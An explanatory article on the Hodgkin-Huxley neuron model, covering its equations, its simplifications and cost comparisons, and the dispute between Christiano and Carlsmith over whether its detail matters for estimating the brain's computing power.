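# Is the detail of the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron model useful for computation?

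## The Hodgkin-Huxley model and the dispute about its usefulness

The Hodgkin-Huxley model is a set of four coupled differential equations that describe how a patch of nerve membrane produces a spike, the brief voltage pulse by which most nerve cells signal to one another. The Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952, and the review *Low-dimensional models of single neurons* (2022) still treats it as the prototype of models that derive the spike from the physical properties of the cell. Both sides of the dispute accept the model's value as biology but disagree about whether its detail is useful for computation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) recorded a claim by the computer scientist Paul Christiano that it is hard to name a function the model helps compute because of a property that simpler components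 lack. Carlsmith also included a one-sentence reply. Both the claim and the reply bear on how much computing power it would take to do what a brain does.

A neuron receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. It sends its output down a single long fibre, the axon. The axon splits at its far end, and each terminal meets another cell at a synapse. When a spike reaches a terminal, it can trigger the release of a chemical that opens channels in the next cell and slightly raises or lowers that cell's voltage. If enough of these changes add up, the next cell fires its own spike. Carlsmith estimates that the human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

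### What Hodgkin and Huxley measured

The squid *Loligo* has an axon so thick that an experimenter can run a wire electrode down its inside. One of the fibres behind the 1952 paper was nearly half a millimetre across. This thickness made the voltage clamp possible, a technique in which an electronic circuit holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. Because the voltage is fixed, none of that current goes into charging the membrane, so the recorded current is the flow of ions across it. Experimenters can separate the sodium current from the potassium current by repeating the measurement with choline in place of the sodium in the sea water.

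Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, summarised the clamp results. Depolarising the membrane (making the inside less negative) causes a rapid but temporary rise in its conductance to sodium, and a slower rise in its conductance to potassium that lasts as long as the depolarisation. Conductance, the inverse of resistance, is how easily ions pass. Both changes are graded and reversible, and depend on the voltage across the membrane, not the current through it. Both conductances also rise very steeply with depolarisation. Over part of the range, an extra 4 mV multiplies the sodium conductance by e, about 2.7.

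They then asked whether these changes were enough to account for the spike. To find out, they needed equations for them.

### The equations

The model treats the membrane as an electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and beside the capacitor run three paths for ions: one for sodium, one for potassium and one for a small "leak" of chloride and other ions. In modern notation the voltage obeys

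```
C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)
```

Here V is the membrane voltage, C is the capacitance, and I is the external current from an electrode or synapses. The constants gNa, gK and gL are the maximum conductances of the three paths. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment.

ENa, EK and EL are equilibrium potentials. Sodium is more concentrated outside the cell and potassium inside, so sodium tends to diffuse in and potassium out. At the equilibrium potential, the electrical force cancels this tendency and no net current flows. For a single ion, the equilibrium potential is (RT/zF) ln(outside concentration / inside concentration), where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, z the ion's charge and F Faraday's constant. *Computation in networks*, an introduction to neural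 modelling, calculates a value of about −101.5 mV for potassium in frog muscle, where the concentration is 124 mM inside and 2.25 mM outside. In each term of the voltage equation, the difference (V − E) between the voltage and its equilibrium value drives the current.

The 1952 constants are C = 1 µF/cm², gNa = 120, gK = 36 and gL = 0.3 mS/cm² (millisiemens per square centimetre of membrane). With V measured as displacement from rest and depolarisation positive, ENa = 115, EK = −12 and EL = 10.613 mV. Modern texts often place rest at −65 mV, which makes these potentials +50, −77 and −54.4 mV. The signs are reversed in the original paper because Hodgkin and Huxley counted depolarisation as negative and inward current as positive. According to the CellML repository of biological models, later versions switched the currents to the modern convention.

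Each of m, h and n follows the same kind of equation:

```
dx/dt = α(V) (1 − x) − β(V) x
```

One can read x as the fraction of gates in the permissive position. Gates in the other position switch over at rate α, permissive ones switch back at rate β, and both rates depend only on the present voltage. At a fixed voltage, x approaches α/(α + β) exponentially, with time constant 1/(α + β). The six rate functions, in units of one per millisecond, are

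```
αm = 0.1 (25 − V) / (exp((25 − V)/10) − 1)     βm = 4 exp(−V/18)
αh = 0.07 exp(−V/20)                           βh = 1 / (exp((30 − V)/10) + 1)
αn = 0.01 (10 − V) / (exp((10 − V)/10) − 1)    βn = 0.125 exp(−V/80)
```

These hold at 6.3 °C. Every rate triples for each 10 °C of warming.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers to fit the shape of the measured curves. The potassium conductance rises with a lag after a step of depolarisation, but falls without a lag when the voltage returns to rest. The fourth power of a variable that obeys a first-order equation behaves the same way, since (1 − e^−t)⁴ starts flat and then climbs, while e^−4t drops at once. Hodgkin and Huxley also offered a physical interpretation, in which potassium can cross the membrane only where four particles are all in the right place, and sodium only where three activating particles are in place (m³) and a blocking particle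 is absent (h).

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the exact form of their equations partly for convenience. A fifth or sixth power would have matched the potassium data better, but they judged the improvement not worth the complication. They also warned that their interpretation was unlikely to be a correct picture of the membrane, and that equations of a very different form could probably have done equally well. They wrote that the model's success should not count as evidence for "anything more than an empirical description" of how the conductances change over time.

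### The membrane at rest

At rest V = 0, and the rate functions give αm = 0.224 and βm = 4. The steady value of m, the sodium activation, is therefore 0.224/4.224, or about 0.053. The same calculation gives h ≈ 0.60 and n ≈ 0.32. Because m is small and is cubed, m³h is only about 0.00009, and the sodium conductance is 120 × 0.00009 ≈ 0.011 mS/cm². The potassium conductance is 36 × 0.32⁴ ≈ 0.37 mS/cm², about 35 times larger.

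The currents nevertheless balance to within rounding. The membrane potential is 115 mV from sodium's equilibrium potential, and sodium carries about 1.2 µA/cm² inward through its tiny conductance. The membrane potential is only 12 mV from potassium's equilibrium potential, but potassium carries 4.4 µA/cm² outward. The leak carries the remaining 3.2 µA/cm² inward.

The speeds of the gates matter as much as their positions. The table gives each variable's steady value and time constant at rest and at 100 mV above rest, roughly the height of a spike.

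| Variable | Role | Steady value at rest | Time constant at rest | Steady value at +100 mV | Time constant at +100 mV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | sodium activation | 0.053 | 0.24 ms | 0.998 | 0.13 ms |
| h | sodium availability (falls as the channels inactivate) | 0.60 | 8.5 ms | 0.0005 | 1.0 ms |
| n | potassium activation | 0.32 | 5.5 ms | 0.96 | 1.1 ms |

### One spike, step by step

Suppose a short shock raises the voltage by 15 mV, a case that Hodgkin and Huxley calculated. At first the gates have not moved, and the potassium and leak currents total about 11 µA/cm² outward, against 1 µA/cm² of sodium current inward. The voltage therefore starts to fall back towards rest at about 10 mV per millisecond.

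The inward sodium current then overtakes the outward current. At 15 mV the steady value of m is 0.25, compared with 0.053 at rest, and m gets most of the way there in about 0.4 ms. Because sodium conductance is proportional to m³, this roughly fivefold increase in m raises the conductance about a hundredfold. If the voltage stayed at 15 mV, the inward sodium current would grow to about 110 µA/cm², ten times the outward potassium and leak current. Instead, the inward current depolarises the membrane further, which opens more sodium gates and lets in more current. The voltage rises rapidly to around 100 mV above rest, slightly below the sodium equilibrium potential.

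Whether this runaway starts depends sharply on the size of the shock. In the calculations, an initial displacement of 7 mV produced a full spike, while one of 6 mV faded away. Larger shocks produced an earlier spike of almost the same shape. The spike is therefore all-or-nothing, even though every term in the equations is smooth.

Two slower processes then bring the voltage down from its peak. The high voltage drives h towards zero with a time constant of about 1 ms, so the sodium path closes even though m stays near its maximum. Over about the same time, n rises and opens the potassium path, which lets potassium flow out. The potassium gates close slowly near the resting voltage, so the voltage dips below rest, towards EK at −12 mV, before it recovers.

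Recovery, which physiologists call the refractory period, takes several times longer than the spike because h and n have time constants of 5 to 9 ms in this range. Until h rises again and n falls, fewer sodium channels are available and a stronger potassium current opposes any new shock. Hodgkin and Huxley tested this by applying a 90 mV shock to the model at various times after a spike. The earliest shock had hardly any effect. Later shocks produced progressively larger spikes, all smaller than a normal one, and real axons responded the same way.

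The equations also produce some less familiar behaviours. If a current holds the membrane 30 mV below rest for a long time and then stops, the model fires a spike, because the hyperpolarisation has raised h and lowered n. A current that rises slowly enough never produces a spike, however large it gets, because inactivation and the potassium conductance have time to build up and counteract it. After a small disturbance, the voltage returns to rest with a damped oscillation. If the model offers computation anything that a simpler unit doesn't, properties like these are the obvious candidates.

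The calculated spikes fit experiment closely, even though Hodgkin and Huxley took every constant from voltage-clamp records, in which no spike occurs, and adjusted nothing afterwards to improve the fit. The peak conductance in their calculated spikes ranged from 31 to 53 mS/cm², depending on conditions, and Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis had measured an average of 40 in 1939. But the calculated peaks were somewhat too sharp, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the potassium conductance rising too early. The model also exchanged too much potassium per spike, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

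Hodgkin and Huxley also limited the scope of their equations to the short-term behaviour of an isolated squid axon. Spikes in other tissues have very different shapes, so even if equations of the same form apply there, they expected at least some of the parameters to differ greatly. The 1952 model also covers only the axon, which is a neuron's output cable, and doesn't represent dendrites or synapses.

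### From one compartment to many

The voltage equation above has only one V because it assumes that the whole patch of membrane is at the same voltage at any moment. *Low-dimensional models of single neurons* calls such a patch "isopotential". A model with this assumption is a single-compartment model, and "the Hodgkin-Huxley model" means this version unless otherwise specified. It is a point neuron, meaning that it has no spatial structure and all inputs arrive at one place.

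An axon is spread out in space, so to model a travelling spike, Hodgkin and Huxley added a term for the current that flows along the inside of the fibre. This current is proportional to the second derivative of the voltage with respect to distance. Solving the resulting equation was laborious, because they had to guess the conduction speed and integrate from the foot of the spike. If the guess was wrong, the voltage diverged to plus or minus infinity, and they corrected the guess until the voltage returned to rest. They calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second for a fibre in which they had measured 21.2.

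Multi-compartment models extend the same idea to the whole cell. The modeller divides the cell body and dendrites into connected pieces, each short enough to have roughly one voltage. Every piece j gets its own copy of the voltage and gating equations, with extra terms for the current that arrives from its neighbours:

```
C dVj/dt = (terms as before, for piece j) + Σk gjk (Vk − Vj)
```

The sum runs over the pieces k that touch piece j, and gjk is the conductance of the cell's interior between pieces j and k. A hundred pieces with only the two 1952 channel types need 400 variables. Models of real neurons usually add more channel types, and the mixture can vary across the dendritic tree.

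In this debate, "detail" can mean either the gating variables that shape a spike at one point on the membrane or the spatial structure that determines how inputs at different points on the dendrites combine before any spike occurs. The single-compartment model has only the gating variables, while a multi-compartment model has both.

*Modeling single-neuron dynamics and computations* (Herz, Gollisch and colleagues, 2006) sorts neuron models into five levels of complexity, a scheme Carlsmith uses. The most detailed are compartmental models, which are meant to reconstruct a particular neuron's physical shape and the electrical properties of its dendrites. Reduced compartmental models have far fewer compartments, but still more than one. Single-compartment models are next, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model is the textbook example. Cascade models leave out ion channels and pass the inputs through a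 series of linear and nonlinear mathematical operations, often with added noise. Carlsmith interprets the units of an artificial neural network as variants of cascade models. Black-box models, the least detailed, relate inputs to outputs without representing the mechanism.

Carlsmith also places the integrate-and-fire model in the single-compartment class. It sums its inputs into one voltage and emits a spike whenever that voltage reaches a fixed threshold, after which a rule added by the modeller resets the voltage. If the voltage decays between inputs, the model is called "leaky". The model has no gates and represents only the time of each spike, not its shape. Models in the same class can therefore differ considerably in biological detail and in the computation they require. By the figures Carlsmith cites, the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes roughly a hundred times as many operations as an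 integrate-and-fire unit.

### How the dispute arose

The question of usefulness came up because Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was trying to estimate when advanced AI systems might arrive, to help it decide which grants to make. Its analyst Ajeya Cotra was working on when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system, and she needed estimates of the brain's computing power for her framework. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the 2020 report to provide those estimates.

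His unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two floating-point numbers, which are stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The target is a task-functional model, meaning one that performs the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, whether or not it works the same way. This is a looser standard than brain emulation, which means simulating the workings of a particular brain closely enough that the simulation behaves as that brain would.

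The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends heavily on the level of detail. Carlsmith cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of neural populations, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. For task performance alone, Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible on the approach he examined most closely. That approach adds up the computation needed to model the signals that cells send each other. This includes what happens at synapses and what he calls firing decisions, the step from a neuron's synaptic inputs to the presence or absence of an output spike. Estimating the computation for firing decisions requires choosing a neuron model, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model is an obvious candidate.

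Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, doubted that its complexity earned its keep. The fullest record of what he said is in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, a set of notes that summarise his points without quoting him. To Christiano, according to the notes, the model's complexity "does not appear intuitively useful for performing a wide range of complex tasks" when one compares it with simpler models. The notes then make this more precise. It is difficult, they continue, to describe any function that meets two conditions:

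- (a) the Hodgkin-Huxley model is a useful computational building block for it;
- (b) that usefulness comes from "some feature it possesses that simpler computational building blocks do not also possess".

A computational building block is a unit, such as a logic gate or a unit in an artificial neural network, that people combine into larger systems to compute functions. They judge it by what it adds relative to the computation it requires. Condition (a) alone is easy to meet, because a Hodgkin-Huxley unit fires when its input is large enough and so can at least serve as a switch. But an integrate-and-fire unit can do the same with much less computation, and condition (b) excludes uses that simpler units share. A function that exploits, say, the rebound spike or the damped oscillation, and that simpler units handle badly, would count against Christiano.

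The claim is only that no examples came to mind, and neither the notes nor the 2020 report offers a proof that none exist. Carlsmith listed it under "Intuitive usefulness", one of a dozen or so considerations about firing decisions, and presented it as a view "from a computer science perspective". He added that "perhaps" one could say something similar of even more detailed biophysical models, which would extend the claim from gating detail to spatial detail.

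Carlsmith replies that people who expect large computing requirements need not hold that biophysical models are strictly necessary. They need only argue for "the overall complexity of a neuron's input-output transformation". He was not defending large requirements himself, and his own estimates lean towards the lower end.

This transformation is the neuron's input-output map, the function from the spikes that arrive at its synapses over time to the spikes it sends out. Brunel, Hakim and Richardson, in *Single neuron dynamics and computation*, likewise describe information processing in a single neuron as the conversion of incoming spike trains into an appropriate outgoing one. The single-compartment equations cover only the last part of that conversion, because they take the current I as given and leave out how thousands of synapses across the dendrites combine to produce it.

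## How far the equations can be simplified

Christiano's second condition requires a feature that simpler units lack, so it matters how far the Hodgkin-Huxley model can be simplified before its behaviour changes. Theorists have reduced its four variables to two, and then to a single voltage with a threshold, and most spikes still occur at the right times. The amount of computation this saves is less certain than the best-known figures suggest.

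### From four variables to two

At rest, the sodium activation variable m responds more than twenty times faster than h or n, so it reaches its steady value almost at once on their timescale. One can therefore drop m's differential equation and set m to that steady value, m∞(V) = αm/(αm + βm), which depends only on the present voltage.

The next step ties h and n together. Both are slow, and they move in opposite directions, since depolarisation lowers h and raises n. With the 1952 rate functions, h + n is 0.91 at rest and would settle at 0.96 if the voltage stayed 100 mV above rest. The match is looser in between (at 20 mV the steady values add up to only 0.71), but if one treats the sum as a constant s, then h = s − n and another equation goes. Two remain:

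```
C dV/dt = I − gNa m∞(V)³ (s − n) (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)
dn/dt = αn(V) (1 − n) − βn(V) n
```

Here, a rise in n closes the sodium path and opens the potassium path, and both changes lower the voltage. A model with only a fast voltage and a slow recovery variable is much easier to study, because its state is a point on a plane.

The FitzHugh-Nagumo model keeps this structure but drops the ion channels:

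```
dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + I
dw/dt = ε (v + a − b w)
```

The variable v represents the voltage and w represents recovery. The constants are a and b, and ε is small, so w changes slowly. The cubic term causes runaway growth in v, because a small rise leads to a further rise when v is at intermediate values and dies away when v is high or low.

The model can be reduced to one variable, the voltage, by freezing h and n at their resting values and letting m respond instantly. With the 1952 constants, the total ionic current is zero at three voltages: at rest, between 2 and 3 mV above rest, and about 114 mV above rest. The middle voltage is a threshold. Below it, the net current is outward and the voltage falls back to rest. Above it, the net current is inward and the voltage rises to the highest of the three. The full model needs a larger shock, between 6 and 7 mV, mainly because m takes time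 to respond and the voltage falls while it does. The simplification therefore keeps the all-or-nothing spike but sets the threshold too low.

With h and n frozen, nothing brings the voltage back down, so the modeller has to add a reset. The result is a kind of integrate-and-fire model.

### A threshold model tested against the original

Kistler, Gerstner and van Hemmen (1997), in *Reduction of the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations to a Single-Variable Threshold Model*, measured how many of the original spikes such a model gets right. Their single variable is a voltage u, which in its simplest version is the sum of two terms:

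```
u(t) = η(t − tf) + ∫ ε(t − tf; s) I(t − s) ds
```

Here tf is the time of the last spike. The function η is the standard shape of a spike and the dip after it, which the model inserts whenever it fires. The function ε is the present effect of a brief current pulse that arrived s milliseconds ago. It also depends on the time since the last spike, because the membrane responds less to input just after firing. The model fires when u rises through a fixed threshold. Kistler and colleagues obtained η and ε by applying short pulses to the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and fitted only the threshold and the short delay between the threshold crossing and the peak of the spike.

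They then fed both models the same fluctuating current, whose value changed randomly every 2 ms, and counted a spike from the threshold model as correct if it fell within 2 ms of a Hodgkin-Huxley spike. Their score subtracts the matches expected by chance, so random firing scores 0 and perfect agreement 1. At firing rates above 30 spikes per second, the threshold model scored about 0.9. When they ignored the effect of the last spike on the membrane's responsiveness, the score dropped to 0.73.

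At lower rates the last spike matters less and interactions between input pulses matter more. The formula above only sums the pulses' effects, so Kistler and colleagues added terms for interactions between two and three pulses. In runs of 10 seconds, the Hodgkin-Huxley model fired 87 times on average. The extended threshold model matched 76 of those spikes and produced 13 extra ones, for a score of 0.86.

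The test was somewhat lenient. After each mistake, Kistler and colleagues corrected the threshold model's record of past spikes so that one error would not cause others, although they found that omitting this correction lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points. The squid equations are also easy to match because they show little adaptation, the gradual slowing of firing under sustained input that is common in the cortex.

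A threshold of 4.7 mV worked best for fluctuating input, but matching the firing rates under constant current required about 9 mV. Kistler and colleagues concluded that the Hodgkin-Huxley model has no strict voltage threshold. Their simplified model still produced the rebound spike after a long inhibitory current, because ε oscillates.

### Two variables and a reset

A more popular compromise keeps a recovery variable and adds a reset. Eugene Izhikevich introduced the best-known example in *Simple model of spiking neurons* (2003):

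```
dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I
du/dt = a (bV − u)
when V reaches 30 mV:  V ← c,  u ← u + d
```

V is the actual membrane voltage in millivolts (not the displacement from rest), time is in milliseconds, and u is the recovery variable. The four parameters a, b, c and d set the type of neuron. The 30 mV in the last line is the peak of the spike, and the threshold comes from the squared term. With b = 0.2 and no input, the model rests at −70 mV, and a sudden shock that pushes it past −55 mV makes the voltage keep rising by itself until the neuron spikes. The threshold shifts with u, so it depends on the neuron's recent activity.

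The adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model uses an exponential in place of the square:

```
C dV/dt = −gL (V − EL) + gL ΔT exp((V − VT)/ΔT) − w + I
τw dw/dt = a (V − EL) − w
after a spike:  V ← Vr,  w ← w + b
```

The exponential represents the opening of sodium channels, and ΔT sets how abruptly they open around the voltage VT. As ΔT approaches zero, the model becomes a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with a hard threshold and an adaptation current w. Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner introduced the model in 2005 and reported that it predicted 96% of the spikes of a detailed Hodgkin-Huxley-type model to within 2 ms.

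A squared term can stand in for so many ion channels because of the way some neurons start to fire. These neurons, called Class 1, can fire at very low rates when the input is only just strong enough. As the input rises, the cell's resting voltage and threshold move towards each other, merge and disappear, a qualitative change called a bifurcation, and the cell starts to fire repeatedly. When they merge, the curve that relates dV/dt to V just touches zero at its lowest point. Any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its lowest point, so a quadratic equation describes the voltage there, whichever channels the cell has.

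In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) wrote that a continuous change of variables can turn any Class 1 system of smooth differential equations into the quadratic integrate-and-fire model, which is essentially his own model without the recovery variable u. On this view, a Hodgkin-Huxley-type model of a Class 1 cell and the quadratic model are the same system in different coordinates.

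But the parabola is only a good description near the bifurcation, when the input is close to the level at which firing begins. A strong input takes the cell far from that point, where the higher-order terms matter and the two models may no longer agree. The argument also doesn't apply to the 1952 squid model, which is Class 2, meaning that its sustained firing starts at a substantial rate. The main evidence for Izhikevich's full model with u is the firing patterns it can produce.

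### Behaviours and costs

Izhikevich compared eleven models on 20 firing behaviours, most of them responses to simple pulses of current. The behaviours include bursts, long delays before a spike, rebound spikes, damped oscillations below threshold, and resonance, in which a neuron responds to a pair of pulses only if they are the right interval apart. Another is accommodation, the failure to fire when a current rises slowly.

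The leaky integrate-and-fire model has only three of the 20 features: it fires steadily under constant input, its firing rate can start near zero and grow with the input, and it adds up inputs that arrive close together. Izhikevich's own model can produce all 20 with suitable parameters, but not all at once, because some exclude each other. He wrote that the Hodgkin-Huxley model can also produce them if its parameters are tuned, but that its behaviour with the original constants is quite limited.

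A model with two variables can produce the rebound spike, the damped oscillation and accommodation, the behaviors that seemed most likely to require the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Their presence alone therefore doesn't meet Christiano's second condition. This comparison covers only qualitative patterns, so the models could still perform differently on a task that depends on the patterns' exact timing. It also doesn't justify using the simplest unit everywhere. Izhikevich thought there was no excuse for simulating the leaky integrate-and-fire model unless one wanted to prove something analytically.

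He also estimated how many floating-point operations each model requires per millisecond of simulated time. He assumed the simplest numerical method, forward Euler, which multiplies the present rate of change by a fixed time step and adds the result to the present value. For each model he chose a step that he judged accurate enough.

| Model | Variables | Time step | Operations per step | Operations per ms |
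|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 1 ms | about 5 | about 5 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 | 1 ms | 7 | 7 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 1 ms | 13 | 13 |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 2 | 0.25 ms | 18 | 72 |
| Morris-Lecar (a two-variable model of barnacle muscle) | 2 | 0.1 ms | 60 | 600 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 4 | 0.1 ms | 120 | 1,200 |

By these figures, the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 90 times as many operations as Izhikevich's and 240 times as many as the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The number of variables explains little of this, since the Morris-Lecar model has two variables, as Izhikevich's does, but takes far more operations. The Hodgkin-Huxley model's shorter time step alone accounts for a factor of ten. Exponentials take up half of its 120 operations per step, because each of the six rate functions contains one and Izhikevich counted each exponential as ten operations.

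### Why the cost ranking is disputed

The choice of time step is the weak point in this comparison. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, instead worked out how small a step each model needs for an accurate solution, using three numerical methods. The leaky integrate-and-fire model still required the least computation, but the Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich models required about equal amounts.

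In *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017) measured processor time directly and compared each simulation with a reference run of the same model with a step of 0.0001 ms. Over 100 ms of steady firing, Izhikevich's model with forward Euler and a 1 ms step produced 9 spikes instead of the reference's 11, and most came at the wrong times. The Hodgkin-Huxley model was also inaccurate at the 0.1 ms step that Izhikevich had assumed for it. With exponential Euler, a method better suited to such equations, it fired 7 times instead of 8.

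With the settings that best balanced accuracy and speed for each model, all three needed a time step of 0.01 ms. Simulating 100 ms then took 4.5 ms of processor time for the leaky integrate-and-fire model, 22 ms for Izhikevich's and 31 ms for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. The Hodgkin-Huxley model therefore took about 1.4 times as long to run as Izhikevich's, not 90 times as long, and about seven times as long as the leaky integrate-and-fire model.

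The gap narrowed because the simple model needed more computation. By Izhikevich's count, the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 12,000 operations per millisecond at a step of 0.01 ms, ten times his published figure. But his own model also needed a more elaborate method, fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which evaluates the equations four times per step and brings the total to roughly 5,000.

Much of the problem comes from the reset. In a simulation with fixed time steps, a spike can only occur at a step, so each reset comes slightly late. In Izhikevich's model, this timing error affects both V and u and builds up from spike to spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has no reset, and its voltage changes smoothly throughout the spike.

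Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) went further in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, concluding that the Hodgkin-Huxley model has a low computational cost and that Izhikevich's has the highest of those they tested. This seems to conflict with the processor times from 2017, and the reason may be how they measured cost. In the 2017 study, they divided each simulation's time by the time of the same model's reference run. The Hodgkin-Huxley reference run took 10.8 seconds and Izhikevich's took 2.6, so the Hodgkin-Huxley model got the better score even though it was slower in absolute terms. The 2020 study also used normalised scores, so its ranking may not mean that Izhikevich's model takes the most processor time. This doesn't affect the finding that the 90-fold gap depends on the time step.

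Whether this kind of accuracy matters depends on the purpose. A neuroscientist who wants to know what a set of equations implies has to solve them accurately, but someone who wants a useful computational building block can treat the crude 1 ms version of Izhikevich's model as a model in its own right, build a network from it and judge the network by its performance. For Christiano's question, the low figure of 13 operations per millisecond may therefore be fair, provided that the crude version still has the behaviours people want.

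Better methods can also reduce the computation the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs. *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks* (Tian and Zhou, 2020) presents a solver that adapts to the difference between the spike and the quieter periods around it. It allowed time steps ten times larger than a standard second-order method and ran more than ten times as efficiently. *Predicting Spike Features of Hodgkin-Huxley-Type Neurons With Simple Artificial Neural Network* reports that a small trained network could accurately reproduce the spikes of several Hodgkin-Huxley-type models without solving the equations.

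### Real neurons

Simple models also do well when compared with living cells instead of other models. In their 2014 review, Brunel and colleagues concluded that recent threshold-based models accurately describe the input-output relations of neurons with varied electrical properties.

Researchers usually test a simplified model by injecting a fluctuating current through an electrode in a neuron's cell body, recording the spikes and checking whether the model can predict them from the current. The electrode supplies the current I in the voltage equation directly, so the experiment bypasses the dendrites, where synaptic inputs combine. Accurate predictions therefore show that a simple model can replace the spike generator, but not whether it can replace the whole neuron.

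More detail doesn't guarantee a better match to real cells either. *Is realistic neuronal modeling realistic?* tested three published multi-compartment models of the layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cortical neuron, on three simple computational challenges. It concluded that such models function poorly outside the specific problems they were built for.

The single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model may be less realistic than a plain threshold at the start of a spike. Brette (2015), in *What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of Spike Initiation?*, noted that the main classes of single-compartment model differ in how they start a spike. In the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the sodium channels go gradually from mostly closed to mostly open as the voltage rises by about 6 mV. In an integrate-and-fire model, the spike starts instantly when the voltage reaches a threshold. In real neurons, the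 sodium channels open abruptly once the voltage at the cell body passes a certain level.

Brette explains this by the cell's geometry. The spike starts in the axon, a short distance from the cell body, and the much larger cell body drains current away from that site. As long as the drain keeps pace with the sodium current, the voltage at the site stays stable. Once the sodium current grows faster with voltage than the drain, the voltage rises abruptly and the sodium channels there open almost together. In a conference talk the same year, Brette (2015) concluded that the integrate-and-fire model describes spike initiation more accurately than the single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model.

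If Brette is right, the threshold is more than a convenient approximation, and the gradual onset in the Hodgkin-Huxley model results from treating the cell as a single compartment. The gradual onset would then be an unlikely source of extra computing power. But his explanation still relies on sodium channels and adds spatial structure, so the biology behind the threshold is more complicated than the single-compartment model, even though the resulting behavior is simpler.

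### What the experts thought

In 2019 and 2020, Carlsmith asked neuroscientists how much detail a neuron model needs, and they disagreed. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was the most comfortable with simple units. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019), he believes that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. He thinks the timing of spikes matters, but the details of how a neuron generates them matter little. He compared this to artificial neural networks, where researchers once thought each unit needed a smooth S-shaped function and later found that one made of straight lines worked as well. He acknowledged that gut feeling and scientific taste largely shaped his views.

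Dong Song of the University of Southern California, who builds implants meant to improve memory, agreed with only part of this. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Dong Song, September 19, 2019* (2019), he argued that Hodgkin-Huxley dynamics are not needed. Many different combinations of ion channels produce the same overall behaviour, so fewer equations should be able to reproduce the same input-output map. But he thought that linear integrate-and-fire units, Izhikevich's model and the models in his own implants were probably not sufficient. He wanted a spiking model with a rich range of input-output behaviour. He conceded that his view would be hard to prove.

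Stephen Larson, who co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons, doubted that very simple models would be enough. One reason he gives in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* (2020) is that a very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forward but can't make it switch to crawling backward without retraining. OpenWorm therefore uses models at roughly the Hodgkin-Huxley level, with some additions, and hopes to simplify them later. Larson thinks that anyone who claims a simplification is safe should have to show it.

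This disagreement comes partly from different goals. OpenWorm aims to match measurements from inside a real worm as well as its behaviour, which is closer to brain emulation than to matching the worm's performance on tasks. Larson thought the worm's 302 neurons might not do very much computation relevant to behaviour. But he also pointed out that almost none of them spike, and that they still send important signals through graded changes in voltage. The reductions by Kistler, Izhikevich and others are designed to preserve the timing of spikes, so their success provides little evidence about neurons that work this way.

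## The argument that the detail adds no useful computing power

Christiano's claim takes up two sentences in Open Philanthropy's notes, which don't spell out what follows from it. Set out in full, the argument would run roughly like this:

1. The detail of the Hodgkin-Huxley model adds to the computing power needed to match the brain's performance only if it does useful work that simpler units can't do as cheaply.
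2. If it does such work, there is some function for which (a) the model is a useful computational building block and (b) its usefulness comes from a feature that simpler building blocks lack.
3. It is difficult to describe any such function.
4. So the detail probably does no such work, and a task-functional model can leave it out.

Christiano stated only the third step. The others are a reconstruction that fits the purpose of Carlsmith's report.

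Devices that do simple things often have complicated physics, which makes the conclusion more plausible. Solving the equations for a transistor takes far more computation than the transistor contributes to a chip. Christiano said that any standard for measuring a brain's computation should give 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when applied to a chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, not the much larger figure needed to model every transistor. The sodium and potassium channels may be a similar case. A cell that has to send a pulse down a long, leaky cable needs some way to stop the pulse from fading, and it has to build that from proteins. The 1952 equations describe an axon, and an axon mostly carries pulses.

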